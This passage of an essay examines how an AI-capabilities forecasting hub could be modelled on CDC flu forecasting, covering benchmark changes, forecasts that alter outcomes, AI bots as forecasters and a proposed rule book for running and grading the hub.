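The hub would also need a rule for when forecasters change their methods. They should be free to improve their models, but for one round they could submit the old model's forecast as well. An official could then tell how much of a revision came from new evidence rather than the new model.

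### No past seasons

Flu returns every winter, so forecasters can learn from earlier seasons. One of Delphi's simplest models bases its range on the seven weeks around the same point in past seasons. AI progress has no yearly cycle, so forecasters can't make the same comparison. Flu teams also became more accurate the longer they took part, perhaps partly because each season gave them another chance to find their mistakes.

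COVID-19 forecasters started without any past seasons to draw on, and their combined death forecasts still easily beat the baseline. That's encouraging for AI, but reported cases gave those forecasters a few weeks' notice of deaths. The closest equivalent for AI might be the computing power that companies use to train their models, and the public record of it is poor. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the sample's closed models from 2026 had a compute estimate.

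Repetition has not solved flu forecasting's hardest problem, predicting turning points, either. The flu ensemble still missed those of the 2025–26 season, twelve years after the first challenge. Data from past seasons seem to help models predict the shape of a typical wave, but not when the current one will turn. AI's lack of past seasons may therefore matter less at turning points than elsewhere, since flu forecasters do badly there even with years of data. But officials most need a warning at turning points, when AI progress speeds up or stalls.

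### A changing measure

Flu forecasters have also had to adjust to changes in measurement, including the switch from outpatient visits to hospital admissions. Such changes are much more frequent in AI. According to the RAND publication, AI models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release.

Costa estimated how METR's switch to a new version of its time-horizon test in January 2026 affected the trend. Across seven systems with results on both versions, each doubling of the time horizon on the old test corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who had predicted the old measure perfectly would therefore have seemed to underestimate progress. Seven systems were too few to measure the distortion precisely. Reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 systems, if they varied as much as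 those seven did.

Much of the evidence also comes from one source, METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's sample. These measurements are useful, but they share tasks and methods, so they are not 52 separate confirmations of a trend. If METR stopped publishing, or its test stopped working for the strongest models, a hub would lose most of the outcomes it could use today.

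### Companies can aim at the target

AI companies can influence the outcome of a forecasting question, whereas flu viruses don't respond to the wording of FluSight's questions. A company can train a model for a particular benchmark, or choose whether to release the model before or after a question closes. If the model was trained for the benchmark, an accurate forecast of its score might still mislead an official about what the model can do on other tasks.

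Mathematicians have shown one way to make this harder. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems that people had solved but not published, so no company could have trained on published solutions. The organisers announced the dates beforehand, and each system had one attempt at each problem in early October. About 30 referees then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

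A company can't easily aim at problems that don't exist yet. But if the next batch is harder, scores could fall even though AI has improved, and with only ten problems, luck could also affect the scores a lot. Organisers could test some older systems on every batch and compare their scores to see how difficult each batch was, much as Costa compared METR's two versions.

Forecasters inside AI companies know about unreleased models, so their forecasts could be very valuable, but they may also be able to influence the results. The hub could publish their forecasts separately and leave them out of the official forecast for any question whose outcome their employer could decide.

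### Forecasts that change the outcome

Like a flu warning, an AI forecast can change the outcome it predicts, but it can either delay or hasten that outcome. A forecast of dangerous capabilities may lead a government to restrict development, or lead investors to put in more money and speed it up.

This does more than make accurate forecasters look wrong. It can give them a reason to be dishonest. Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack has a 40% chance of succeeding if officials do nothing. For each percentage point in the published forecast, officials take enough precautions to lower that chance by half a point. The accurate forecast is 26.7%, because publishing it reduces the actual chance to 26.7%. But the forecaster gets a better expected Brier score by publishing 32.5%:

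| Published forecast | Chance after officials respond | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 26.7% | 26.7% | 0.196 |
| 32.5% | 23.8% | 0.189 |

The higher number leads to more precautions, which make the attack less likely to succeed and so easier to predict. The incentive is worse when a forecast helps to bring about the event. Suppose a milestone also starts with a 40% chance, but each percentage point in the forecast attracts enough investment to add half a point to that chance. The accurate forecast is then 80%, with an expected score of 0.16. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 90% and improves the expected score to 0.10.

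The Brier score reliably rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. An ensemble helps because one team among forty can barely move the published median, so it has little to gain from exaggerating. A single official forecaster would have much more influence.

Policy changes make long-range forecasting difficult, even when those changes aren't responses to a forecast. The Flu Scenario Modeling Hub, which collects projections of flu seasons under different assumptions, says that even the best disease models perform poorly beyond three or four weeks, partly because policy and behaviour change. AI forecasters who look a year ahead face similar uncertainty about regulation, chip exports and investment.

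Conditional forecasts address part of this problem. A hub could ask forecasters for the chance that AI will reach a certain level by the end of 2027 if Congress passes a licensing law by June, and the chance if it doesn't. These answers are also more useful because, according to the RAND publication, a 20% forecast alone reveals little about whether an official's decision would change the odds.

However, graders can score only the forecast whose condition comes true. If such laws had a 30% chance of passing, a hub would need about 230 questions about what would happen under them to get 69 outcomes. The two forecasts also don't directly measure the law's effect. Congress might be more likely to pass the law after an alarming leap in AI abilities, so forecasters could reasonably expect more capable AI if the law passes, even if it slows development.

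### Rare harms

No scoring system can test forecasts of rare disasters quickly enough to be useful. Telling an annual risk of 1% from one of 2%, with the same error rates as before, would take about 800 independent years of data. The CDC can score its seasonal flu forecasts because flu comes back every year, but that record is little evidence of how well it can foresee the next pandemic.

A hub could instead forecast events that would probably come before a disaster, such as AI systems passing tests of hacking skill or causing smaller incidents. Those forecasts would be easier to grade. Someone would still have to judge how likely each event was to lead to serious harm, and accurate forecasts of the events would not show that this judgement was right.

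### AI systems as forecasters

Metaculus's professional forecasters led the best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. Metaculus calculates these points from the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a team would lead by 20 points if it gave the right answer 61% and the other team gave it 50%, and by 0.26 points if it gave 50.1% instead of 61%. According to Wilson, the summer gap was too small to show which team was better, though four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Judging by the statistical result he reports, confirming a lead that small would take roughly 900 times as many questions.

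Bots could give an AI hub far more forecasts, since they can answer every question every day, try hundreds of conditional versions and explain each answer. This would help officials notice changes sooner. But if 274 bots answered 40 questions, the hub would have 10,960 forecasts and only 40 outcomes to score them against, so it would be no easier to learn whose probabilities to trust.

Other tests score bots on many more outcomes, on different subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute ranks new entrants on ForecastBench after at least 225 questions about economic and other data have resolved, which typically takes about ten days. By contrast, Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) notes that the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete directly, has only about fifty questions a season and involves a lot of luck.

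Testing bots on old questions would be quicker than waiting for new ones to resolve, but it is unreliable because a bot may already have the answers from its training or a web search. According to *AIA Forecaster*, this is often the main obstacle to using fixed sets of past questions. The problem is especially bad for AI milestones because news of each new record spreads widely online.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI tied to prediction markets "will move when the market moves", while superforecasters can ignore news that doesn't deserve a reaction. It also cites Metaculus's finding that professionals had led "by a large margin", but the 2026 results have made that finding out of date. The objection about markets still matters for a hub, because many questions about AI capabilities have no active market for a bot to follow.

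Bots could also dominate an ensemble. If 40 people gave an event a 20% chance and 274 bots gave it 60%, the median would be 60%. Many of the bots might run on the same few language models and make the same mistakes. A hub could limit the bots' influence by first combining the forecasts within each group, then giving people, bots and statistical models equal weight. It would also have to consider who made the bots' language models, since some would come from the companies whose progress the bots were forecasting.

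### A minimal rule book

A government agency could fund an AI forecasting hub and choose its subjects, while a university or research institute ran it, as happened with COVID-19 forecasting.

1. Ask about ten measured quantities every quarter, such as the length of coding and cybersecurity tasks that the best available model completes 80% of the time. Each question names the version of the test, the models that count, the computing budget, the treatment of cheating and the day on which graders will read the result. When a test changes, run both versions on about 30 systems if possible. Add a few yes-or-no and conditional questions, and score them separately.
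2. Collect a median, a 50% interval and a 90% interval for one, two and four quarters ahead. Time-stamp every forecast and publish it after the deadline. Forecasters also enter the latest known result, which doesn't count towards their score. CDC encourages flu teams to do this because it can reveal calibration problems.
3. Publish the code for a trend baseline before the first round. It extends the previous two years of results and bases its intervals on the size of its past errors. A second baseline repeats the current record. Recruit human forecasters from the first round too, because nobody can collect their forecasts afterwards.
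4. Update on the same day each quarter. Hold an extra round within two weeks if three or more of the ten results fall outside the ensemble's 90% intervals.
5. Give the grading to people who don't submit forecasts, work for an AI company or belong to the agency that uses the results. They publish their reasons, along with the data that anyone would need to repeat the scoring.
6. Stop publishing forecasts at a given horizon if four or more of the ten results miss their 90% intervals in two quarters running. Keep collecting and scoring them, and resume publication after two quarters with no more than two misses each.

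The fifth rule would avoid a weakness of the CDC's season outlook, in which the forecasters judged their own doubtful cases. The sixth would replace the judgements that the CDC and the COVID-19 hub made after their case forecasts had failed. Under an earlier version of FluSight's rules, the CDC asked teams to use their judgement about which forecasts to submit each week, which could mean holding back any they believed to be poorly calibrated. A team that did this could also avoid being scored in the hardest weeks, so a hub should decide centrally which forecasts to withhold.

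If the ten results were independent, calibrated forecasts would produce four or more misses in only 1.3% of quarters, while forecasts whose intervals missed half the time would do so in 83%. But one surprising model could cause several misses at once, so the rule waits for a second bad quarter. For year-ahead forecasts, a single surprise could still trigger a suspension, because three more rounds would already have been issued but not yet scored. Suspending them would be reasonable, since officials relying on those forecasts would need to know they were out of date. The rule couldn't take effect at that horizon until 15 months after the first round.

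The hub's ten main questions would produce 40 outcomes a year, ten each quarter. Assuming the same correlation of 0.5 as for flu, each quarter's ten would count as fewer than two independent outcomes, and the whole year's as about seven. Officials would need a little over a year to find out that the 90% intervals were missing half the time, and nine or ten years to find out that they were missing a fifth of the time.
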